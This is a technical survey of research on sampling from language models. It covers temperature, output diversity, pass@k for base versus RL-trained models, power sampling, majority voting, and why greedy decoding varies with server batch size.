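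Some of this mixing may come from errors by the judge, which agreed with human labels only 81% of the time. Random errors would make even a perfect ranking look mixed. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, since "Ineeded" is plainly wrong and the Darth Vader story is acceptable.

In a further test, the researchers restricted the first two tokens to ones they had found to be valid, then let the model continue normally. With this filter, the average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The variation across tasks was large, at 0.12 to 0.15 for each method. The filter also drew evenly from the valid tokens it found, so part of its advantage may come from spreading probability more evenly among valid tokens rather than from better separating valid tokens from invalid ones.

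Larger models in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families ranked tokens only slightly better than smaller ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured a related fault, a mismatch between how unpredictable a model's own text is and how well the model predicts human text, and found that it also shrinks very slowly as models grow.

### Drawing numbers from a stated distribution

A request for "a random city" doesn't specify how likely each city should be. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* avoids this problem by asking for one number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. The researchers sampled each of 12 models 1,000 times on each of 36 such prompts, at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. The paper labels the models "base", but they include instruction-tuned ones, so the results don't show how untuned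 models behave.

They measured the share of replies that were valid numbers and the distance between those numbers and the target:

W = (1/N) Σ_i |x_i − q_i|

Here x_i is the i-th smallest of the N valid numbers, and q_i is where that number should fall in the target distribution. The score is W divided by the width of the target's middle 90%. A model that always gave the mean when asked for draws from a normal distribution would score 0.24. Qwen3-14B scored 0.246 at T = 1, so its draws were about as far from their targets as that model's would be.

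Raising the temperature to 3 reduced Qwen3-14B's distance only to 0.209, and at that temperature no model gave valid numbers more than 30% of the time. Most models kept their validity up to T = 1.5 and lost it soon after. GPT-OSS-20B went from 99% valid at T = 1 to 78% at T = 1.5 and 18% at T = 2. At T = 5, almost no outputs were valid.

A model can also answer with a valid but absurd number. At T = 1, GPT-OSS-20B once gave a number of about 10³¹ when asked for a draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. One such answer can dominate a prompt's average distance. Higher temperatures made these answers more common in the Llama models, GPT-OSS-20B and the smallest Gemma, so their distances grew enormously.

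Unlike changing the temperature, fine-tuning can change which tokens rank highest. Two versions of fine-tuning used 24 other families of distributions. One trained the model on the correct probability of every next token, and the other on many random draws from the target distribution. Both typically cut the distance from the target by a factor of two to four. For Qwen3-14B, the distance fell to 0.097 with the first version and 0.116 with the second, with over 99% of replies valid at T = 1.

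The researchers then gave temperature an unrealistic advantage by choosing the best setting for each prompt after seeing the results. The fine-tuned versions still came closer to the targets for ten of the twelve models. The exceptions were the two smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B with the best temperatures came closer than either of its fine-tuned versions, but under 10% of its replies were valid at any temperature. Gemma-3-1B came closer than one of its fine-tuned versions but not the other.

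Training on numbers also helped some models with requests for things like cities, names and animals. The share of distinct answers among Qwen3-14B's 100 attempts at each prompt rose from 11% to 49% with the first version of the training. The share fell in both Llama models, from 52% to 18% in the smaller one. The training could damage other abilities. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a 100-question sample of GSM8K dropped from 62% to 2 or 3%, while Qwen3-14B's rose slightly.

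### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in responses to 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a motto or a product description. They sampled 50 responses to each request from 25 models at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9, then compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

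In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto word for word, but they come from the same company and may well share training data. When Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p at 0.1, near-duplicates became less common, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. As in the example with ten cities, min-p may have removed many of the alternatives that the higher temperature had made more likely.

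Researchers disagree about how much repetition a similarity of 0.8 represents. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible replies to one request will share a topic and a format. Using the original responses from 43 models, they compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Ordinary pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The stricter comparison therefore still shows some repetition, but much less than the first one suggested.

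Counting ideas directly gives a clearer picture. In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues chart metaphors about time and describe two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. In the original data, 90% of responses used a river and 3% used weaving, alongside many rarer images. In new responses from 15 models, 80% used a river. These counts contradict the description of two clusters, but they are strong evidence of repetition on this prompt and don't depend on embeddings. However, repetition is easier to find on this prompt than on most, since time was among the least varied of twelve topics.

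Neither study shows that models are more repetitive than people, who have also compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Training for coverage

Training with a different loss can put more probability on valid alternatives without a change in temperature. Verine and colleagues judged stories by precision and recall, as in the earlier OLMo comparison. When they raised the temperature, recall rose little or not at all, then fell. They therefore tried losses that give more weight to tokens with low probability under the model. One of these multiplies the usual loss on each token by p^(1 − α), where p is the model's current probability for that token. With α = 1.4, the loss on a token at 1% gets about six times as much weight as the loss on a token near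 100%.

That loss raised the recall of a small OLMo model from 8.9% to 11.9% but cut its precision from 81.4% to 54.2%. A second loss, which ignores tokens the model already predicts well, raised recall to 12.6% and left precision almost unchanged at 81.3%. The same kind of loss reduced precision more on Llama-3.2-3B, from 77.4% to 59.9%, while raising recall from 8.1% to 19.0%. A user can then lower the temperature to regain some precision. The new losses were sometimes less stable in training than the ordinary one, and only someone able to train the model can use them.

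### Thinking in several languages

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) changed the language in which reasoning models think. They started the model's reasoning with a phrase in the chosen language, then told it to answer in English. For each of 100 open-ended requests, they drew 15 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and counted how many were meaningfully different.

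Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different answers when it thought in English, 6.2 when it thought in Hebrew, and 6.6 when it used 15 languages once each. The 15-language mixture at T = 1 produced about as much variety as thinking in English at T = 2. Thinking in other languages lowered average quality scores by only 1 to 2 points out of 100. Answers were generally more varied when a language's internal representations were further from those of English. Part of this variety may come from weaker command of some languages. In a DeepSeek model, thinking in Hebrew reduced quality from 96 to 89.

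Xu and Zhang also measured the spread of answers to World Values Survey questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 changed the spread by between −1 and +8 points across four models, while mixing languages added 10 to 21. In their results for Qwen3-32B, asking for novel answers gave a spread of 53.4 and mixing languages gave 50.4, which contradicts their statement that mixing languages always did best.

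### Asking for variety

Changing the prompt requires no access to the weights or the sampler. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request on 15 models, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. All five increased the variety of the embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled, so it's unclear whether the rewordings produced more ideas.

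Asking for several answers in one reply increases variety more directly, because the earlier answers become part of the model's input. Fifty separate requests for a city all start from the same probabilities, so the same city is the most likely answer each time. In a list, repeating a city already named would be an unlikely way to continue. This probably explains much of the extra variety that Zhang and colleagues obtained by asking for several answers with their probabilities, and why a plain request for many answers did about as well in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*.

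A prompt can also add randomness by having the model write a random string and then work out its answer from that string, a method called String Seed of Thought. On a subset of the number prompts, *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* found that this reduced Qwen3-14B's distance from the target from 0.246 to 0.164, but only 60% of the replies were valid. For Qwen3-4B, 4% were valid. When the possible answers are known, as with cities, drawing from a list with an ordinary random number generator takes less compute and is more reliable. This doesn't work for stories or ideas, because nobody can list them in advance.

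## Drawing many answers: when a base model catches up

Variety also helps in mathematics and programming if someone can check the answers, because only one attempt has to be right. The metric pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At k = 1, a tuned model usually beats the base model it came from. Several studies have found that the gap closes as k grows, and that the base model sometimes ends up ahead.

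### How more attempts can reverse a ranking

If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The benchmark score is the average of this value over the questions. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and two models have the following chances of solving them on each attempt.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@20 |
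|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Base | 50% | 10% | 30% | 94% |

The tuned model hardly needs extra attempts on the first question, and extra attempts can't help it on the second. Pass@1 therefore depends on how reliably a model solves questions, while pass@k at large k depends mostly on how many questions it has any realistic chance of solving.

Researchers have to estimate p from samples, and putting the observed share of right answers into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoids this. It takes n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the c right ones:

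pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no right answer. If 2 of 10 answers are right, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no right answer, so pass@5 is 78%. The simpler formula would give 67%.

### Twenty attempts at mathematics and clinical calculations

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared pass@20 for base and tuned versions of models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the larger base models scored slightly higher than their tuned versions on GSM8K. Kimi-K2, the largest, solved 97.9% before tuning and 95.8% after. Without examples, the tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored 33 points lower than its base model. On MedCalc,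 a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations, base models led in six of eight pairs, by 6 to 33 points.

These gaps probably exaggerate the base models' advantage. The tuned models' answers came from ordinary repeated sampling, but the base models' came from a method that starts one answer with each of the most probable first tokens and continues greedily. That method guarantees different openings, and tuning narrows a model's choices most at the opening. The tuned Llama 3 70B also scored about 58% on GSM8K without examples and 91.5% with them. A model that can solve nine in ten of these problems is unlikely to fail on four in ten over twenty attempts just because the examples are missing. Much of the gap may come from how it formatted its answers or how the grader parsed them.

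Another reason to doubt the two largest gaps on MedCalc is that the base models behind them, SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B, are unrelated but have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error. Results also depended on the grading program. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points with one program and 0.8 with another. Tuning clearly helped some small models on Math-500, raising Llama-3B from 29% to 67%. The study is reasonable evidence that large base models come close to tuned ones in mathematics when they have twenty attempts, but weak evidence that they are better.

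### Before and after reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They sampled models from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, using the same prompts, T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The starting models were true base models for mathematics, but were already tuned for programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on MATH-500 and Omni-MATH, a set of hard competition problems.

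| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the chance of solving an Omni-MATH problem in one attempt, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 5 percentage points. The base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, while the trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ones.

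They also write that base models consistently overtake trained ones on every benchmark, but their figures don't support this. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six versions beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three beat it very slightly on Omni-MATH. There is better evidence that base models catch up with trained ones than that they overtake them.

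Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on 120 AIME problems from four years.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
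| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

The base models needed more than a hundred attempts per problem to match the trained models. With only a few attempts per problem, the trained models were clearly better.

Raising the trained model's temperature does not recover the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the output was as unpredictable as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on their smaller trained model, and the original setting of 0.6 gave the best pass@256.

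Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining the two models in a hybrid, where both score every position. At the roughly 4% of positions where their most probable tokens differ, the hybrid takes the trained model's token, and everywhere else it samples from the base model. With Qwen3-4B, the hybrid solved 19.0% of problems in one attempt, nearly as many as the trained model, and 67.5% in 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model. Its lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, although this way of preserving it requires running two models at every step.

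The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the improvement in pass@1 from training. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, made its performance much worse.

### Lucky guesses

One objection to pass@k is that a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and a large k gives it many chances to do so. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. On a question with four options, twenty random guesses almost always include the right option.

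Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, and 23 of them had at least one such attempt. On AIME, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, the researchers found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six.

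Judging whether a solution is valid is not straightforward, however. The paper prints two base-model solutions as correct, and one of them, about the possessions of 900 residents of a town, contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Its method is right, but its final answer is correct only because the two errors cancel.

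Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and is hard to get right by guessing. Lucky guesses therefore probably inflate pass@k in mathematics without explaining the whole effect.

### Whether different training can go further

Another reply is that the reinforcement learning in these studies was too short or poorly targeted. In Yue and colleagues' run, more training steps reduced pass@256, but sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k. They leave open whether a much larger run could overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that longer, carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve.

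Cai and colleagues also explain why ordinary training may stall. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward is 0, so no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would get at least one right answer in under 1% of groups of eight.

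To remedy this, they first find problems that the model solves only after many attempts or fails to solve in 256. They then train the model on a stronger model's solutions to about twenty of these problems before applying reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 had risen 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

This shows that post-training can extend coverage, but not that reinforcement learning alone did so. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every k they tested, and the curriculum includes a little such training. In addition, at least three of the five "base" models in the curriculum study had already been tuned, since the paper uses "base" for any starting model.

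### Someone has to pick the right answer

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right, even if nobody can tell which one. A programmer with good tests or a mathematician with a proof checker can find the right attempt, but someone asking a factual question usually can't.

Without a checker, the usual method is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, its pass@20 is 99.9%, but majority voting becomes more likely to return the wrong answer as more samples are drawn.

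Zhang and colleagues report both measures for Qwen3-4B at 16 attempts. The figures below are averages over the four years of AIME problems.

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 16 | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| Trained | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

Choosing by vote among sixteen answers from the base model was slightly less accurate than taking one answer from the trained model. The right answer lost the vote on almost half of the problems that the base model solved at least once. A base model's high pass@k is therefore mainly useful to someone with a reliable way to check answers.

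### Raising whole texts to a power

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more likely, a better sampling rule might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose drawing whole texts with probability proportional to

p(text)^α

where p is the base model's probability for the text and α is greater than 1. They call this the power distribution. Unlike a low temperature, which acts on one token at a time, it takes account of what can follow.

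Suppose the first token is A with probability 55% and B with probability 45%. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B only one. Each text starting with A then has a probability of 5.5%, and the one starting with B has 45%.

| Rule | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling (T = 1) | 55% | 45% |
| T = 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Squared probability of whole texts | 13% | 87% |

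At T = 0.5, the sampler squares the token probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, which favours A. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours B instead, because A's ten texts get 0.055² each, or 0.03 in total, while B's single text gets 0.45², or 0.20. Lowering the temperature therefore makes B's text, the most probable one, less likely than it is under ordinary sampling. Karan and Du argue that this matters in reasoning, where a token can have a high probability because many continuations are possible, although none of them is very probable. Their argument depends on the assumption that texts with a higher probability under the model are more likely to be correct.

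Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at T = 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
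3. The program accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)]), where q is the probability that the rewriting would produce that version. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block, and the process repeats.

Dividing by q(new) corrects for rewriting producing some versions more often than others. The method generates about 10 × length / (4 × 192) times as many tokens as writing the answer once. This is 8.8 times as many for the average answer of 679 tokens, and would be 40 times as many at the limit of 3,072 tokens.

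### What the sampler gained

Karan and Du set α to 4 and compared one answer from their sampler with one answer from the same model after GRPO training on mathematics problems. HumanEval tests programming.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
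| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics, beat it in programming, and had a higher pass@k for every k above 1 on MATH-500. But most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from the low temperature, which requires no extra computation. On MATH-500, power sampling added 3 to 8 points beyond low-temperature sampling. Its largest advantage over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence about sampling because GRPO had made that model worse. Phi-3.5-mini is also an instruction-tuned model, although the paper lists it among the base models.

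Later methods apply the same idea faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) removes the repeated rewriting and reports cutting waiting time more than tenfold. *Power-SMC* (2026) writes many candidate texts in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. It reports similar accuracy to Karan and Du's sampler at 7 to 40 times the speed.

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 compared with sampling at T = 0.6, but gave no consistent improvement on the harder AIME problems. With Qwen3-4B, the share of AIME attempts that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The gain on MATH-500 came from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve, since eight runs of power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for eight runs of ordinary sampling.

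Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these samplers work for the reason their designers give. They found that in practice the samplers fall far short of sampling from the power distribution and mostly keep the most probable candidate. A much simpler method did about as well. It generates 16 answers in parallel at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, copies the four most probable and discards the others. On MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for a low temperature alone.

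Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into answers that were much too short. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so short texts tend to have the highest probability, and raising probabilities to the fourth power exaggerates this. The existing samplers avoid the problem because they don't reach the power distribution they target. Training did help the tuned version of the model, which scored 78.4% on MATH-500, 3 points more than with a low temperature. With an exponent α of only 1.5, its pass@k at large k also rose above that of ordinary sampling, so a little sharpening may bring out solutions that the model rarely samples.

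Power sampling can also conflict with majority voting. Suppose three different solutions, each with a probability of 10%, lead to the right answer, and a fourth, with a probability of 20%, leads to a wrong one. The right answer wins an ordinary vote by 30% to 20%. But if power sampling raises each solution's probability to the fourth power, the wrong answer gets 84% of their combined weight.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, measured the effect by taking eight answers to each question and weighting them as the power distribution would. This lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score on competition mathematics fell from 34.1% with equal votes to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single answer. Pass@k can't detect this, because it depends only on the total probability of right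 answers and not on whether a wrong answer has a higher probability. Weighting answers by their rank within the group and capping the advantage of the top ones avoided the large losses, but improved on equal votes in only five of the nine cases.

### Choosing a temperature for many attempts

A low temperature usually suits a single attempt, but it can waste many attempts by repeating the same answer. Suppose a model solves an easy question 90% of the time at T = 0.3 and 70% at T = 1, and a hard one 0.1% of the time at T = 0.3 and 5% at T = 1. With one attempt per question, the average success rate is 45% at T = 0.3 and 38% at T = 1. With fifty attempts, the average chance of at least one correct answer is 52% at T = 0.3 and 96% at T = 1.

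Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured such curves for four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, either greedy decoding solved it and the success rate fell as temperature rose, or greedy decoding failed and the success rate rose to a single peak before falling.

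They define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of solving it at its best temperature:

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

A question with a 1% success rate has a hardness of about 100. The average best temperature changed with hardness, so the best setting also depends on the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, temperature matters mainly for questions with a hardness between roughly 30 and 600, because a model will almost certainly solve a question of hardness 5 and fail one of hardness 10,000 at any temperature.

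Spreading the attempts over several temperatures can help, because different questions have different best temperatures. Orly and colleagues worked out the best possible split for each number of attempts. It beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts.

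Splitting attempts between temperatures gains little because each question then gets fewer attempts at a temperature that suits it. Suppose two questions each have a 4% success rate at their own best temperature, almost none at the other's, and 3% at a temperature in between. With 50 attempts per question, making 25 at each best temperature solves each question 64% of the time, while making all 50 at the middle temperature solves each 78% of the time. Splitting does better only if the success rate at the middle temperature is less than about half the best rate, and for questions of similar difficulty it is usually higher than that.

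A user who can test a model on sample questions should therefore choose a single temperature suited to the number of attempts they plan to make. The sample doesn't have to match the real questions closely in difficulty, since even heavily skewed samples usually led to settings that reduced performance by less than 10%. If testing isn't practical, the user can reasonably spread attempts evenly over a range of temperatures, which did only slightly worse in these experiments than a well-chosen single temperature.

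## One thousand runs at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the same model and prompt should always produce the same text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) tested this with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large tuned model. The model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time, and produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching in full.

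All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have split many more times later, since no complete text appeared more than 78 times. When the researchers changed how the server did its arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were the same.

### How the order of addition changes a sum

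Computers usually run language models using numbers with few significant digits. The common bfloat16 format has between two and three decimal digits of precision. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,008, but the computer's result depends on the order of addition.

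A longer sum can have many possible results, depending on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, using a much more precise format, and got 102 different totals. To produce a single logit, a language model computes many sums, some with thousands of terms, and rounding errors carry over from each layer to the next.

### Why the order depends on other users

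A server processes requests from several users together in a batch to make better use of its graphics processor (GPU), which has many cores that work at the same time. With a large batch, the software can give each core whole sums to compute. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. Splitting a sum changes the order in which its numbers are added.

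Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. Other users' requests can therefore change the logits for a prompt very slightly, although no information passes between requests.

The batch in which a server processes a request can change the result. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and always got exactly the same result. But they got different results for one row when they multiplied it alone and when they multiplied it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. A common explanation leaves out the batch and says that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Some GPU operations do add each core's result as soon as it is ready, but the lab points out that a language model normally uses none of them when it computes the next token. A server that received exactly the same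 requests in the same batches would return the same texts, however many cores it used. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also calls the parallel-hardware explanation incomplete for this reason.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports this account with a measurement that compared text run through a small model alone and in batches of various sizes. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the software was using one of a few fixed orders of addition, since random timing would have given slightly different results each time.

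Mixture-of-experts models can depend on the batch in another way. *DiFR* (2025) notes that their sub-networks may have limited capacity, so which ones process a token can depend on what other requests are running. The Feynman model is a mixture of experts, but competition for capacity probably played no part there, because changing the arithmetic alone made all the texts identical.

### From a rounding error to a different text

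A rounding error changes the output of greedy decoding only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how close they have to be, using Qwen2.5-0.5B with 16-bit numbers. Running the same text alone a second time changed nothing, but moving from a single request to a batch of 32 changed the most probable token at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Probabilities of 40% and a little over 38%, for example, differ by 0.05 in logits. Only 4.3% of all positions had a gap smaller than that.

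Less precise number formats produced more changes. In a separate comparison, the most probable token changed at 320 positions with bfloat16, at 45 with float16, which keeps three more binary digits of precision, and at none with 32-bit numbers.

A single changed token can alter the rest of the text. In a version of the model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics, batching changed the preferred token at about 0.65% of positions. Answers averaged 119 tokens. For that length, the earlier formula for how small risks add up over a long answer, 1 − (1 − r)^n, predicts at least one change in 54% of answers, and 53.8% actually differed. At the same rate, over 99% of 1,000-token answers would differ.

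*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* describes the variation left at T = 0 as an effective temperature slightly above zero. The comparison is reasonable because a very low temperature also has little effect except when tokens are nearly tied. At T = 0.05, two tokens with logits 0.05 apart would be chosen about 73% and 27% of the time, while a token a full logit behind the leader would have about a 1 in 500 million chance.

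Testing only one sequence length can make a system look deterministic when it isn't. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on sequences of 384 tokens, putting the input in a batch of 8 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of positions. With 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried changed the gap at any position. Presumably the software happened to add numbers in the same order at that length, regardless of batch size.

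### Whether tuning reduces near-ties

Post-training usually concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which may give tuned models fewer near-ties and so make them repeat themselves more reliably at T = 0. This is only an inference, because having fewer likely tokens doesn't guarantee a clear leader. Two tokens at 50% each have a branching factor of only 2, but they are exactly tied, so a rounding error can decide between them. If one token has 30% and seventy others have 1% each, the branching factor is about 36, but the leading token is 3.4 logits ahead and a rounding error won't change the choice.

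Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced the number of changed tokens by 22% on text like the training text. That supports the inference, but the fine-tuning was a short run on one kind of text, not the full post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. They also found that 79 to 81% of positions had a gap below 4 in two base models processing general prose, compared with 41% in a much smaller tuned model answering mathematics questions. They attribute that difference to the setting, because the models processed different text. A proper test would compare a base model and its tuned version on the same text.

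Training can also create near-ties. In an early version of their method, the researchers trained a model to put the correct token well ahead of its competitors. When the correct token started in third or seventh place, the training moved it up until it almost tied with the leader. The typical gap shrank from 1.125 to 0.625.

Their final method widens the gap between the model's two highest-ranked tokens. It reduced the share of answers that changed with batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%, and it didn't help on programming problems. The remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before. Training can therefore make near-ties less common, but it can't guarantee identical output, and the Feynman model still produced 80 different texts after full post-training.

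### Batch-invariant computation

Batch-invariant computation guarantees identical output by adding the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one fixed procedure for all batch sizes, which ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, is harder to fix. It sums over all the text so far, and the software often has to split that sum among cores to run quickly. For a text of 1,000 tokens, ordinary software makes four pieces of 250 if the GPU has room for four. At another moment it might make two of 500. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

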